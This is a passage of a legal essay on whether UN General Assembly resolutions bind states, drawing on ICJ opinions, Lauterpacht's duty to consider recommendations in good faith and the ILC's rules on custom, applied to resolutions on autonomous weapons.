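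The Assembly has used very strong language before. In resolution 1653 of 1961, it declared that any state using nuclear weapons would be "committing a crime against mankind and civilization", and that such use was contrary to international law. Several powerful states voted against it and others abstained. Falk, a very sympathetic reader of the resolution, described it as a weak legislative claim aimed at public opinion. The states with nuclear weapons continued to plan for their use.

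An impressive title does not make a resolution binding. *The Charter of Economic Rights* (Brower, 1975) describes how developing countries, frustrated by a widening gap in wealth, sought a legally binding commitment from rich countries. In December 1974 the Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, but only as an ordinary resolution.

A strong verb can show that the Security Council intends to bind states, but the Assembly has no power to bind them on weapons. Carlos Romulo, who signed the UN Charter for the Philippines, later told the Assembly that it had no power to impose peace but did have the moral authority to demand it. His description fits what the Assembly did in 2025, when it "demanded" human control over nuclear command systems.

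The firmer wording that campaigners want on autonomous weapons would therefore have political value. A government that voted for a text demanding human control would find that text harder to ignore, and journalists and opposition parties could quote it. On the strict view, the text would still not change the government's legal duties.

### What its defenders concede

Hardly anyone who holds this view claims that the Assembly can never bind a state. The ICJ made its 1966 statement "subject to certain exceptions not here material". Dewey accepted that the Assembly could legislate through "housekeeping" resolutions, and he quoted a 1955 opinion by Hersch Lauterpacht, a British judge at the ICJ, that the Assembly's decisions do not bind members "save where otherwise provided". Its decisions on the budget are the obvious exception.

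The more important concession for autonomous weapons is that a resolution can contain rules that bind states independently of it. Rosalyn Higgins, later the ICJ's president, wrote in 1963 that Assembly resolutions "are not per se binding". In the same passage, which Falk quotes, she added that any rules of general international law they contain bind states with or without the resolutions, and that the resolutions as a whole are a rich source of evidence of custom. One such rule is the prohibition on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which the Assembly reaffirmed in resolution 80/57.

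The arguments from San Francisco, the 1966 judgment, consent and verbs all support the conclusion that a state does not come under a duty merely because the Assembly has adopted a text. It does not follow that the resolutions are legally worthless, as some people claim. A letter between neighbours about where their fence stands transfers no land, but a judge in a boundary dispute may still want to read it. Lauterpacht argued in the same 1955 opinion that a member state has a legal duty to consider a recommendation in good faith, even though it may decide not to follow it.

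## The view that the resolutions have limited legal effects

Lauterpacht's duty is part of a more moderate view of the legal effects of Assembly resolutions. Supporters of this view agree that a state may decline to follow a recommendation. But they point out that some paragraphs take legal effect within the UN regardless of which states voted against them, and that even a plain recommendation may oblige a state to explain its decision to the Assembly.

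### Paying for an operation one opposed

In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, the Assembly created a UN force to supervise a ceasefire in Egypt. Four years later the UN sent a much larger operation to the Congo, and the Assembly appropriated $100 million to run it for the first ten months of 1961. Some governments considered one or both operations illegal and refused to pay for them. In December 1961 the Assembly asked the ICJ whether spending on the two operations counted as "expenses of the Organization", which members must bear under Article 17 of the Charter.

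The objectors had a respectable argument, which the International Court of Justice set out and rejected in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). They argued that only the Security Council may decide on action to keep the peace, while the Assembly may only discuss, study and recommend. In their view, the Assembly therefore could not make anyone pay the expenses that result from its recommendations.

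The Court held, by nine votes to five, that the costs were expenses of the UN. It said that some of the Assembly's decisions, including those on the budget, have "dispositive force and effect", meaning that the vote itself settles the matter.

The Court also made it hard for members to avoid paying for an operation by challenging the operation itself. It presumed that the UN has the power to take action that suits one of its stated purposes. Even if the wrong organ ordered the operation, the UN might still have to bear the cost. A government could therefore believe that a force should never have existed, vote against it, and still owe its share. Some found this outrageous, and in the UN General Assembly's record of the debate that followed in its budget committee, one delegate complained that members were financing the two operations "in violation of the Charter".

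The Soviet Union kept refusing to pay despite its obligation, and by 1964 it owed enough to lose its vote under Article 19 of the UN Charter. The other members avoided a confrontation by holding almost the whole session without votes, and in 1965 the United States stopped pressing the General Assembly to apply the article.

Under the Court's reasoning, the Assembly could set up the force in Egypt and charge all member states for it, but needed Egypt's consent to station the force there, because only the Security Council can order coercive action. By the same logic, the Assembly could create a body to inspect autonomous weapons and put the cost in the UN budget, and Russia would owe its share. But the inspectors could enter a Russian drone factory only with Russia's consent.

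The Assembly also has real but limited powers over membership. It can suspend or expel a member state only if the Security Council recommends it, which reverses the two organs' usual roles. Any permanent member of the Council can veto the recommendation.

### Paragraph 105 of the Namibia opinion

The Charter expressly gives the Assembly its budget and membership powers. It is less clear whether the Assembly can sometimes do more than recommend without an express Charter power. The main authority on this question is a sentence in the ICJ's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia about resolution 2145, by which the Assembly ended South Africa's mandate over the territory in 1966.

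Critics of that resolution objected that the Assembly was not a court and so had no authority to find that South Africa had broken the mandate. They also said it had acted as both party and judge and had purported to transfer territory. The International Court of Justice (1971) rejected all these objections. It held that the UN had taken over the League of Nations' role as supervisor of the mandate, and that a supervisor may end such an arrangement for a serious breach without the consent of the state that committed it. South Africa had plainly refused to report or to accept supervision.

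In paragraph 105 the Court then said more generally that, although the Assembly normally makes recommendations, it would be wrong to assume that it cannot adopt, "in specific cases within the framework of its competence", resolutions that "make determinations or have operative design". A determination is a formal finding about a legal position, for example that a right has ended. A resolution with operative design is meant to change the legal position itself, rather than urge others to change it.

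Lawyers disagree about how much this covers. On a generous reading, the phrase "within the framework of its competence" excludes very little, because the Assembly's competence under Articles 10 and 11 extends to everything in the Charter, including disarmament. Supporters of this reading can also cite paragraph 126, where the Court said that the end of the mandate and the illegality of South Africa's presence were "opposable to all States", including states outside the UN, which had never agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions.

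The narrower reading fits the rest of the opinion better. The Court traced the Assembly's power to the mandate, a legal arrangement that provided for international supervision. It also relied on its own rulings of 1950 and 1962 that South Africa's authority over the territory depended on the mandate, so the Assembly was largely applying what the Court had already decided. The Assembly lacked the power to make South Africa leave, so it turned to the Security Council. The Court held that UN members had to treat South Africa's presence as illegal because the Council had decided so under Articles 24 and 25.

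Two of the fifteen judges, Fitzmaurice and Gros, voted against the Court's first conclusion, according to the note to *I.C.J. Advisory Opinion on the Legal Consequences for States* (1971). Fitzmaurice denied that the Assembly had any power to end the mandate. In *The role of the United Nations General Assembly in advancing accountability*, Ramsden (2021), who favours an active Assembly, reads paragraph 105 of the opinion as apparent support for the idea that the Assembly may hold some authoritative powers. But he also concedes that a claim to a general binding power would meet a serious objection, because the Charter does not support it and too little UN practice does.

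Suppose the Assembly voted that a particular drone could not distinguish soldiers from civilians and that its use was therefore unlawful. On a broad reading of the Assembly's powers, this finding would have some legal force of its own. On the narrower reading, it would be an opinion, perhaps an influential one, because no treaty gives the Assembly authority to supervise the use of drones.

States could agree to be bound by the Assembly's recommendations. In the peace treaty with Italy after the Second World War, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and France promised to accept and carry out the Assembly's recommendation on the future of Italy's colonies if they could not agree on it themselves. They failed to agree, and Ramsden lists the resolutions on Libya, Somalia and Eritrea that then bound them. The obligation came from the treaty, since the Assembly was still only making recommendations.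 No treaty on autonomous weapons contains such a promise.

### The duty to consider a recommendation

Lauterpacht also developed his account of the duty in a case about South West Africa. In 1950 the ICJ had advised that the Assembly could supervise the territory, but not more strictly than the League had. In 1954 the Assembly adopted a rule that it would decide questions about South Africa's reports by a two-thirds majority. South Africa objected that it could have vetoed such decisions in the League's Council. The Assembly asked the Court whether the rule was acceptable, and the judges unanimously said it was.

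Lauterpacht (1955), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Lauterpacht*, reached that result by different reasoning. South Africa had lost its veto, but the supervision was no stricter overall because the Assembly's recommendations, unlike the Council's decisions, did not oblige it to comply. Since this argument depended on how weak recommendations are, Lauterpacht took care to say that they are not legally worthless.

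Lauterpacht argued that a state that receives a recommendation about a territory it administers must give it "due consideration in good faith" and, if it decides not to follow the recommendation, explain why. This duty, "however rudimentary, elastic and imperfect, is nevertheless a legal obligation". He thought that practice supported this view. When the UN's Trusteeship Council recommended considering universal suffrage for Western Samoa, the administering government declined, but explained that imposing such a radical change would be inconsistent with respect for Samoan culture. In 1952 Britain told an Assembly committee that UN bodies were "perfectly entitled to be informed" of what administering states had decided about their resolutions.

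Lauterpacht added that on proper occasions a recommendation can give legal authorisation to states that choose to act on it. Such authorisation is useful to a state that wants to do something of otherwise doubtful legality, but it matters little for autonomous weapons, because a government needs no permission from the Assembly to refrain from buying them.

According to the most quoted part of the opinion, each refusal to follow a recommendation may be lawful by itself. But a state that persistently disregards repeated recommendations on the same subject may at some point cross "the imperceptible line between impropriety and illegality" and be guilty of an abuse of right, which means using a right it has in a way that defeats the right's purpose. The risk of crossing the line increases as the Assembly's judgment approaches unanimity.

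Helge Klaestad, a Norwegian judge in the same case, accepted a duty to do almost the same things but denied that it was a legal duty. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Klaestad*, Klaestad (1955) wrote that South Africa had to consider a recommendation in good faith and tell the Assembly what attitude it had decided to take. This duty, however "real and serious", could "hardly be considered as involving a true legal obligation".

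Klaestad was less cautious about states that vote yes. He thought South Africa could become legally bound to comply with a recommendation if it had voted for it, as it would have been in the League's Council. On that view, the 164 states that voted for resolution 80/57 might owe more than the six that voted against it, which would be odd. The analogy is weak, though, because a concurring vote in the Council helped to make a decision that bound South Africa, whereas a vote in the Assembly normally helps to make a recommendation. Even if Klaestad were right, the supporters of resolution 80/57 would have bound themselves to little more than further talks.

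The usual objection to Lauterpacht's duty is that nothing specific follows from it. A state could consider a resolution briefly, give short reasons and carry on as before. Lauterpacht himself called these obligations "intangible and almost nominal" compared with the state's freedom to decide. His evidence is also a problem, because nearly all of his examples come from trust territories, although some of his language covers UN members generally. Administering governments gave reasons partly because most of the trusteeship agreements committed them to collaborate fully with the Assembly, and states have made no comparable promise about their weapons.

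Later support for a general duty comes mostly from cases about other organisations. In 2014, in Australia's case against Japan over whaling, the ICJ said that Japan had to give due regard to the recommendations of the International Whaling Commission. Japan had accepted this duty, and the Court linked it to a duty to cooperate. In its 1980 opinion on the World Health Organization's regional office in Egypt, the Court held that the organisation and Egypt had to consult each other in good faith, partly because of the "very fact" of Egypt's membership. The scholar Blaine Sloan built on that opinion to argue that a state that cannot follow an Assembly recommendation must consult the UN about other ways to achieve the recommendation's aim.

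Ramsden thinks these authorities support a duty to "consider and explain" under the UN Charter. Article 2(2) is an obstacle, because it requires good faith in fulfilling "obligations", and a recommendation isn't one. Ramsden answers that good faith should govern all of a member's dealings with the UN. That is reasonable, but it assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute, and Ramsden admits that the Assembly has done little to develop such a duty in practice. The Assembly has sometimes condemned states for ignoring its recommendations, but all the cases Ramsden cites concern South Africa under apartheid.

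### Which paragraphs take effect inside the UN

In the resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI, most paragraphs that take effect without any state's agreement begin with "decides" or "requests". The table lists these paragraphs for resolutions 79/62 and 80/57, and the paragraphs in resolution 80/58 that set up the Geneva exchanges.

| Resolution and paragraphs | What the Assembly set in motion | Who has to act |
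|---|---|---|
| 79/62, paragraphs 7 and 9 | Two days of open consultations in New York in 2025 | The Secretariat, as organiser |
| 79/62, paragraphs 10 and 11 | Support for the consultations, and timing them after a meeting of the expert group "if possible" | The Secretary-General |
| 79/62, paragraph 12 | An item on the provisional agenda for 2025 | The Assembly |
| 80/57, paragraph 4 | An item on the provisional agenda for 2026 | The Assembly |
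| 80/58, paragraphs 9 and 10 | A three-day exchange in Geneva in 2026, and a written factual summary | The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs |

The meetings were held or scheduled more or less as ordered. Reaching Critical Will's *2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* dates the New York meeting to 12 and 13 May 2025. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs scheduled the Geneva exchanges for 15 to 17 June 2026.

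In the other seven paragraphs of resolution 79/62, the Assembly only made comments or requests. It welcomed the number of submissions, encouraged states to join the expert group's work, and called upon the group to finish its mandate, preferably by the end of 2025. It also invited the group's chair to brief the New York consultations. The word "invites" seems to reflect the fact that the chair answers to the parties to the CCW, and the Assembly can't give orders to experts working under another treaty. In resolution 80/57, the three paragraphs before the agenda item are all comments or requests to states.

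The paragraphs in the table bind the Secretary-General, the UN's staff and the Assembly itself, at least until the Assembly votes otherwise. They can require an unwilling state only to pay money. According to the United Nations, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against resolution 80/58. Those five states still owe their shares of whatever the Geneva exchanges added to the UN's regular budget.

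Setting up a meeting can still have political effects. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that discussions on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025, and that this took only a majority vote. The Assembly used the same kind of power that year to create a scientific panel on AI.

### A state that votes no every year

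Suppose a government votes against every resolution on autonomous weapons, as Russia did from 2023 to 2025, and then uses drones in battle that choose their own targets. Lauterpacht's duty would still apply to it, because the duty applies to members regardless of the majority. The government would have to consider the Assembly's recommendations in good faith and, if it declined to follow them, explain why.

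The Assembly has recommended very little to states beyond further talks, and has not asked anyone to stop deploying autonomous weapons. A government that sends a delegation to Geneva, debates the draft and explains its vote in New York has probably done everything Lauterpacht would require, even if it is using its drones at the same time.

A government that skipped the talks and never gave a reason would be in a worse position. Lauterpacht would say it had breached a small legal obligation, and Klaestad would say it had failed in a serious but non-legal duty.

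An abuse of right would be much harder to show. The vote on resolution 80/57 came close to the near-unanimity Lauterpacht had in mind, but he was thinking of a succession of recommendations about the conduct of one state, and the Assembly has named no state in these texts. The argument would be stronger if the Assembly asked governments to stop using a defined type of weapon and repeated the request for ten years, and one government kept deploying the weapon without explanation.

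Even then, the duty would be hard to enforce. The ICJ can decide a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction. The Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion on whether the duty exists, but the opinion would not be binding. The Security Council could act, but Russia and the United States, which both voted against resolution 80/57, can veto its decisions.

That leaves the Assembly, which Ramsden calls the ultimate judge of whether a state has considered its recommendations in good faith. The Assembly can condemn the state or, in an extreme case, reject its delegates' credentials, as it did to South Africa in 1974 after three vetoes in the Security Council had blocked expulsion. It is very hard to imagine a majority doing this to a major military power over a failure to give reasons.

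Lauterpacht described a precedent for a milder method. In 1950 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report what administering governments had done about its resolutions on trust territories and, where they had done nothing, the reasons they gave. The Assembly could ask for the same kind of report on autonomous weapons. In 2023 it asked for states' views on the weapons, but not for their reasons for declining to follow a recommendation.

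## The view that resolutions can show, shape or interpret binding law

A government could explain itself to the Assembly every year, as Lauterpacht wanted, and still be breaking the law, because a rule outside the resolution may bind it. On the most generous view, a resolution can help prove such a rule, interpret it, or simply restate it.

### Nicaragua and the vote as evidence of belief

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for, among other things, arming and training the contras, a rebel movement. The UN Charter bans the use of force, but the United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation about disputes arising under multilateral treaties, which include the Charter. The Court therefore had to decide whether customary law contained the same ban (ICJ, 1986).

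Both governments said that it did, but the Court did not rely on their agreement alone. Two states can create a treaty rule by agreeing on it, but their shared view that a rule is customary is not enough to make it so. The Court therefore had to satisfy itself that state practice confirmed the rule.

To find out what states believed, the Court relied largely on the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, resolution 2625. It held that a court may deduce *opinio juris*, "with all due caution", from the attitude of states towards such resolutions. It also held that consent to the text may amount to accepting the rule itself, apart from the Charter, so a vote for the declaration can be evidence of custom and not only a repetition of a state's treaty promise.

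Besides the declaration, the Court cited as evidence a 1928 resolution of American states condemning aggression, the 1975 Helsinki declaration, and the United States' own pleadings, which had called the Charter's ban "customary and general international law".

After finding the rule, the Court used Assembly texts to fill in its details. It relied on the 1970 declaration for the duty not to organise or encourage armed bands to enter another state, and on a 1974 resolution defining aggression for the idea that sending armed bands can count as an armed attack if the violence is grave enough. It declined to extend that idea to a state that only supplies rebels with weapons.

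The Court also considered what delegates said when they voted. The United States had voted for a 1965 declaration against intervention but told the First Committee that the text was "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". The Court noted this but pointed out that the 1970 declaration repeated the essentials of the 1965 text and that the United States had made no similar statement about the later one. A government that wants its yes vote to carry no legal weight therefore has to say so, including when a later resolution repeats the same content.

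The judgment is weakest on state practice. The Court sensibly required that states generally act in line with a rule and treat departures from it as breaches. Even a state that defends its conduct by claiming an exception strengthens the rule. But the Court then quoted declarations at length and examined rather little conduct, while conceding that violations of the principle of non-intervention were "not infrequent". It could rely on so little evidence of conduct because neither government denied that force was generally unlawful. Ten years later, it had to consider resolutions whose main claim the most powerful states rejected.

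### Why the resolutions against nuclear weapons fell short

In December 1994 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) remains its fullest account of what a series of resolutions about a weapon can prove.

The Court began by observing that states need no legal permission to use a weapon. They make weapons illegal by prohibiting them, as they had done with biological and chemical weapons. The Court found several treaties that limited the acquisition, deployment or testing of nuclear weapons, but none that generally banned their use. In paragraph 64 it turned to customary law.

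Some states told the Court that the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 was a sign that even the states that had them felt legally bound not to use them. Others replied that, as part of deterrence, they had always reserved the right to use these weapons in self-defence, and that the occasion had fortunately not arisen. The Court said that the international community was "profoundly divided" on the point, and it could not find *opinio juris* in fifty years of non-use.

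The two groups also disagreed about the resolutions. Starting with resolution 1653 in 1961, the Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal. Opponents of the weapons said the series showed that a customary ban existed. The other group said that the resolutions were not binding, did not declare any existing custom, and had not won the approval of all the nuclear powers or of many other states.

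The opponents also made a more careful argument, that the resolutions applied the old rules of war to a new weapon without creating new ones, and were only the "envelope" that contained those rules. If so, the negative votes did not matter, because voting against a resolution does not release a state from a rule that already binds it.

In paragraph 70 the Court set out the test that lawyers have used ever since. Assembly resolutions are not binding but "may sometimes have normative value", because they can be evidence that a rule exists or that *opinio juris* is emerging. To decide whether a particular resolution is such evidence, a court looks at its content and the conditions of its adoption, and asks whether states believe it has a normative character. A series of resolutions may also show *opinio juris* developing gradually.

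The content of the anti-nuclear resolutions was weak evidence of *opinio juris*, and the conditions of their adoption were weaker evidence still. In some of them the Assembly called the use of nuclear weapons a direct violation of the Charter, but in others it said that their use "should be prohibited", which suggests that it was not already illegal. The focus of the series also sometimes shifted to related matters. Several of the resolutions had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The Court saw in them "a clear sign of deep concern" but not *opinio juris*.

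In paragraph 72, the Court noted that resolution 1653 listed older declarations and treaties, described the effects of nuclear weapons, and then applied general customary rules to those weapons. The Court reasoned that if a specific rule against nuclear weapons had existed, the Assembly could simply have cited it.

This inference is fair but narrow. In a town with no bylaw about electric scooters, riding one on the pavement may still break a bylaw against riding vehicles there. Someone who argues from the vehicle bylaw more or less admits that there is no scooter bylaw, without conceding that riding a scooter there is legal. Similarly, the Court showed only that the Assembly knew of no ban aimed at nuclear weapons in particular.

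In paragraph 73 the Court considered the Assembly's yearly request that states conclude a convention prohibiting the use of nuclear weapons. It took the request as a sign that a very large part of the world wanted such a ban but had not yet adopted one. It found that a customary ban could not emerge while the majority's "nascent" *opinio juris* conflicted with other states' strong adherence to deterrence.

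A call for a treaty is weaker evidence that no customary rule exists than the Court suggested. In 1946 the Assembly affirmed that genocide was already a crime under international law and, in the same resolution, began the drafting of a convention against it. As Ramsden notes, the ICJ later accepted that the principle bound states without any treaty. States may want a convention to define a crime, to provide for trials, or because they expect the guilty to dispute the custom. The anti-nuclear resolutions failed to establish a customary rule mainly because states that owned nuclear weapons, and had built their defence on them, opposed the resolutions.

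By eleven votes to three, the Court found no comprehensive and universal ban on nuclear weapons as such in custom or treaty.

### How the resolution on colonial independence succeeded

In 1965 Britain separated the Chagos Archipelago, in the Indian Ocean, from its colony of Mauritius, and it kept the islands when Mauritius became independent in 1968. The Assembly later asked whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius. The answer depended on whether the right of peoples to self-determination was already customary law between 1965 and 1968, and the states in the proceedings disagreed about that.

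The International Court of Justice (2019) quoted its 1996 test and applied it to resolution 1514, the Assembly's December 1960 declaration on colonial independence. On content, the resolution affirmed that "all peoples have the right to self-determination" and stated that immediate steps "shall be taken" to transfer power. It also called any attempt to break up a country's territory incompatible with the Charter. On the conditions of adoption, 89 states voted yes and 9 abstained. No participating state denied that the right to self-determination existed, and some abstaining states explained that they were worried about the time needed to put it into effect.

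The Court also considered practice. Eighteen countries became independent in 1960, and the peoples of another 28 territories exercised their right to self-determination over the rest of the decade. The Court saw "a clear relationship" between the resolution and the decolonization that followed. It concluded that resolution 1514, though formally a recommendation, was declaratory of customary law.

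Britain's separation of the islands raised the narrower question of whether the right belonged to the people of the whole colony or only to those in whatever part the colonial power chose to release. The Court relied on the resolution's paragraph about territory and on the fact that nobody could show it a case after 1960 in which a UN body had accepted such a detachment as lawful.

The table compares resolution 1514 with the first of the anti-nuclear resolutions.

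| | Resolution 1653, nuclear weapons (1961) | Resolution 1514, colonial independence (1960) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote (for, against, abstaining) | 55–20–26 | 89–0–9 |
| Central claim | Use of nuclear weapons is contrary to the Charter and a crime | All peoples have the right to self-determination |
| Position of reluctant states | Nuclear powers denied that any ban existed | None denied the right, and some wanted more time |
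| Later practice | Deterrence continued | Dozens of territories became independent |
| The ICJ's finding | No *opinio juris* on illegality | Declaratory of custom |

The vote alone does not explain the difference, because state practice also mattered. If France and Britain had voted for resolution 1514 and still kept all their colonies, the Court would have had a text but no practice to support it. The Court's reasoning is also hard to apply to other subjects. The Charter names self-determination as one of the UN's purposes and obliges colonial powers to develop self-government. The Court said that the Assembly was responsible for overseeing how they did so, but the Assembly has no comparable role over armies.

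In a joint declaration published with the opinion (International Court of Justice, 2019), Judges Cançado Trindade and Robinson wrote that the Court should have put greater emphasis on the Assembly's resolutions. In their view, the resolutions showed the continuing development of *opinio juris*.

### Resolutions in the opinions of 2024 and 2025

The Assembly has since tried to put its own resolutions before the Court as law. When it requested the July 2024 opinion on Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory, it asked the Court to consider the rules and principles of international law, "including" the Charter, humanitarian law and relevant Assembly resolutions (quoted in International Court of Justice, 2024, summary). Listing resolutions this way does not make them binding. The Court had already held in its 2019 Chagos opinion that the Assembly's mention of its resolutions in a question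 did not prejudge their legal content. In both opinions, the Court treated self-determination as existing law.

The Court's opinion on climate change (United Nations, 2025) offers a closer parallel to the votes on autonomous weapons. In 2022 the Assembly had recognised a human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, by 161 votes to none with 8 abstentions. The Court cited that resolution and concluded that the right was essential for the enjoyment of other human rights. But it used the resolution only as supporting evidence, reasoning mostly from human rights that states had already accepted, and it did not say outright that the new right was customary law.

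### The International Law Commission's Conclusion 12

The International Law Commission is a body of legal experts whom the Assembly elects to help it codify and develop international law. In 2018 it finished a set of conclusions on how to identify custom, and Conclusion 12 deals with resolutions. It has three paragraphs, which come to this:

- A resolution cannot, of itself, create a rule of customary law.
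- It may provide evidence of a rule's existence and content, or contribute to its development.
- A provision in it may reflect a customary rule if somebody establishes that the provision corresponds to a general practice that states accept as law.

Under the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, whether a resolution is evidence of custom depends first on its precise wording, in both the preamble and the operative paragraphs. This includes whether the drafters referred to international law or avoided doing so. The negotiations and explanations of vote are considered next. The degree of support is "critical", and resolutions that attract negative votes or abstentions are unlikely to reflect custom. Even a widely supported provision cannot be evidence of a customary rule if practice is absent,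 different or inconsistent.

That is a fairly strict reading of the ICJ's cases, and at least one member of the International Law Commission said so in the 2018 debate. The member argued that the Court had treated the Friendly Relations Declaration as customary law in *Nicaragua* and in a later case about armed activities in the Congo, whereas Conclusion 12 reduced such resolutions to mere evidence of it. The complaint has some force as a description of how the Court wrote those judgments. Yet a court that finds a declaration to be a correct statement of custom will naturally quote it afterwards, as lawyers quote a good textbook.

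The Institut de Droit International had given resolutions more weight in its Cairo conclusions, *Resolutions of the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1987). Under these, a resolution that declares existing law and passes without negative votes or abstentions creates a presumption that it states the law correctly, which an objecting state may try to rebut. Many negative votes weaken a resolution, and so do a few if they are "qualitatively significant". The phrase presumably covers votes by all the nuclear powers against a resolution on nuclear weapons.

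Another of the Commission's conclusions is that a state is not bound by a customary rule if it objected while the rule was still forming, provided that it states its objection clearly, makes it known to other states and maintains it persistently. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. Voting no every year and explaining why is one of the easier ways to build a record of objection.

The conclusions are not binding either. In *Identification of customary international law* (2018), the resolution that annexes them, the UN General Assembly "takes note" of the text and encourages its dissemination. Their authority comes from how carefully the Commission gathered what courts had already done.

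### Votes, practice and "instant custom"

Critics of the generous view object that it would let states create law through words alone. The International Law Commission lists "conduct in connection with resolutions" both as a form of state practice and as a form of evidence of *opinio juris*. If one vote counts as both, a large majority vote seems enough to create a customary rule, even if no state has done anything else.

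The International Law Commission's conclusions on customary international law call for assessing practice and acceptance as law separately, and for assessing all of a state's available practice as a whole. If a government regularly votes against a weapon but keeps buying it, its practice is inconsistent, and the Commission would reduce the weight of both the votes and the purchases. Repeated resolutions may show that a belief is spreading, which is what the International Court of Justice meant by a series, but repetition adds little evidence of practice because the resolutions are still statements of what states think.

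There is a good argument for counting the votes of states that have few other ways to act. An observer learns nothing from the fact that a country without nuclear weapons does not use them. Protests, declarations and votes are almost the only conduct open to such a country, and the Commission accepts that practice includes "verbal acts". If only operational conduct counted, the few governments that own a weapon would alone decide whether it was lawful.

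Even if states' statements count, the conduct of the states that own the weapons still matters. In a 1969 case on dividing the North Sea's continental shelf, the ICJ required extensive and virtually uniform practice, including that of states "whose interests are specially affected", for a treaty rule to become custom. States that own a weapon would seem to be specially affected, though a country downwind of a nuclear explosion could claim the same.

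A bolder theory holds that customary law can form without state practice. In 1965 the lawyer Bin Cheng suggested that the Assembly's unanimous resolutions on outer space might have produced "instant" customary law. He argued that only *opinio juris* was necessary and that practice was just a way of proving it, so if every state declares that it accepts a rule as law, there is no need to wait for them to act on it.

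Space was a promising case for resolutions to become law, because the two states able to reach it agreed with each other and no older practice conflicted with their position. But a Soviet delegate told the UN's space committee in 1963 that it would be useful to begin with resolutions and that "full legal form could be developed later". The remark suggests that the Soviet government did not regard such resolutions as already law.

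The Commission rejected the theory in its commentary, saying that the mere adoption of a resolution, or of a series of them, does not create custom. It did accept that custom needs no particular length of time to form as long as the practice is general, and it mentioned space law and the law of the sea as fields where rules have sometimes developed quickly. This seems the right place to draw the line, because even a new rule should require states to have acted in accordance with it.

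The Commission warns that states often vote for political or other non-legal reasons, and so repeats the Court's phrase "all due caution". A short statement by a minor delegation that it regards a paragraph as existing law may therefore be better evidence of legal belief than a dozen silent votes in favour.

### Resolutions that interpret a treaty

An argument from interpretation partly avoids the problem of practice. States are already bound by the treaties they have joined, so if they agree on what a treaty means, that meaning binds them through the treaty. The General Assembly is the one place where nearly all the parties to the UN Charter express a position together.

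The delegates at San Francisco in 1945 discussed who should have final authority to interpret the Charter and gave it to no one. According to Ramsden, they thought it inevitable that each UN body would interpret its own powers in the course of its work. One of their committees added that an interpretation would not be binding if it was not "generally acceptable" to the members. This makes general acceptance necessary for an interpretation to be binding. It does not strictly follow that general acceptance is sufficient, though some writers conclude that it is.

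The general law of treaties supports the argument better. Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account any subsequent agreement between the parties about its interpretation, and any subsequent practice in applying the treaty that establishes their agreement. Such an agreement need not be another treaty, and a resolution may record one. *Nicaragua* supports this reading as well as the one about custom. The Court remarked that consent to the 1970 declaration was more than an "elucidation" of the Charter, which suggests that it was at least an elucidation. Ramsden also reports that the International Law Commission acknowledged that a 1996 resolution on terrorism, which the Assembly adopted by consensus, might record such an agreement.

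The Vienna Convention refers to a subsequent agreement between "the parties", which seems to mean all of them. In the 2014 whaling case, the ICJ said that International Whaling Commission resolutions adopted by consensus or unanimous vote might count as subsequent agreements. It refused to treat several of the resolutions before it that way, partly because Japan had not supported them.

Ramsden argues that the UN Charter needs less than unanimity, because its drafters wrote "generally acceptable" and the Court has applied something like that standard:

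- The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members, yet the Council had long adopted resolutions when one of them abstained. The ICJ upheld this in 1971 because members had generally accepted the practice.
- The Assembly adopted Uniting for Peace in 1950 by 52 votes to 5, with the Soviet Union opposed. It claimed the right to recommend action when the Council was deadlocked, despite the limit in Article 12, and began using that right at once over Korea.
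- In its 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel was building in Palestinian territory, the ICJ found that the Assembly's practice under Article 12 had legitimately evolved. One of the resolutions it appears to have relied on had drawn 16 negative votes and 23 abstentions.

Ramsden argues persuasively that nobody has a veto over every reading of the Charter. But all three examples concern the division of work among UN bodies, where the organisation needs a settled practice to function and no state takes on a new duty towards another. Ramsden recognises this distinction but denies that it calls for a different standard, because the Court has also used Assembly texts to interpret duties owed by states. The best example is the Friendly Relations Declaration, which passed by consensus, so it doesn't show what happens when a military power objects.

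A resolution can interpret only existing text, and the International Court of Justice noted in its 1996 Nuclear Weapons advisory opinion that the Charter neither expressly prohibits nor permits any specific weapon, including nuclear weapons. The Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons a direct violation of the Charter, but the Court did not adopt that reading. Several of those resolutions had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, which would have been the same problem whether the Court treated the resolutions as evidence of custom or as interpretations of the Charter.

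Treaties on the conduct of war cover weapons more fully, but their parties are not quite the same states as the UN's members. The CCW, for example, has fewer parties than the UN has members. To treat an Assembly vote as an agreement on what the CCW means, a lawyer would have to show that the CCW's parties had agreed on the point, and a majority that includes non-parties does not show that.

### Resolutions that restate existing law

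The most modest argument is that a resolution may simply repeat a rule that already binds states. It is also the hardest to refute. Under the Institut's Cairo conclusions, a state may qualify its approval of such a resolution, but a reservation cannot free it from existing law. A treaty rule also still binds the treaty's parties when the Assembly copies it into a recommendation.

The "envelope" argument of 1996 rested on this idea, and the Court accepted much of it. The Court found no specific ban on nuclear weapons, then asked whether the general rules of humanitarian law applied to them. It said that states must never make civilians the object of attack, and so must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. States must also not cause unnecessary suffering to combatants. The Court held that these rules bind every state, including those that have not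 joined the treaties, because they are "intransgressible principles of international customary law".

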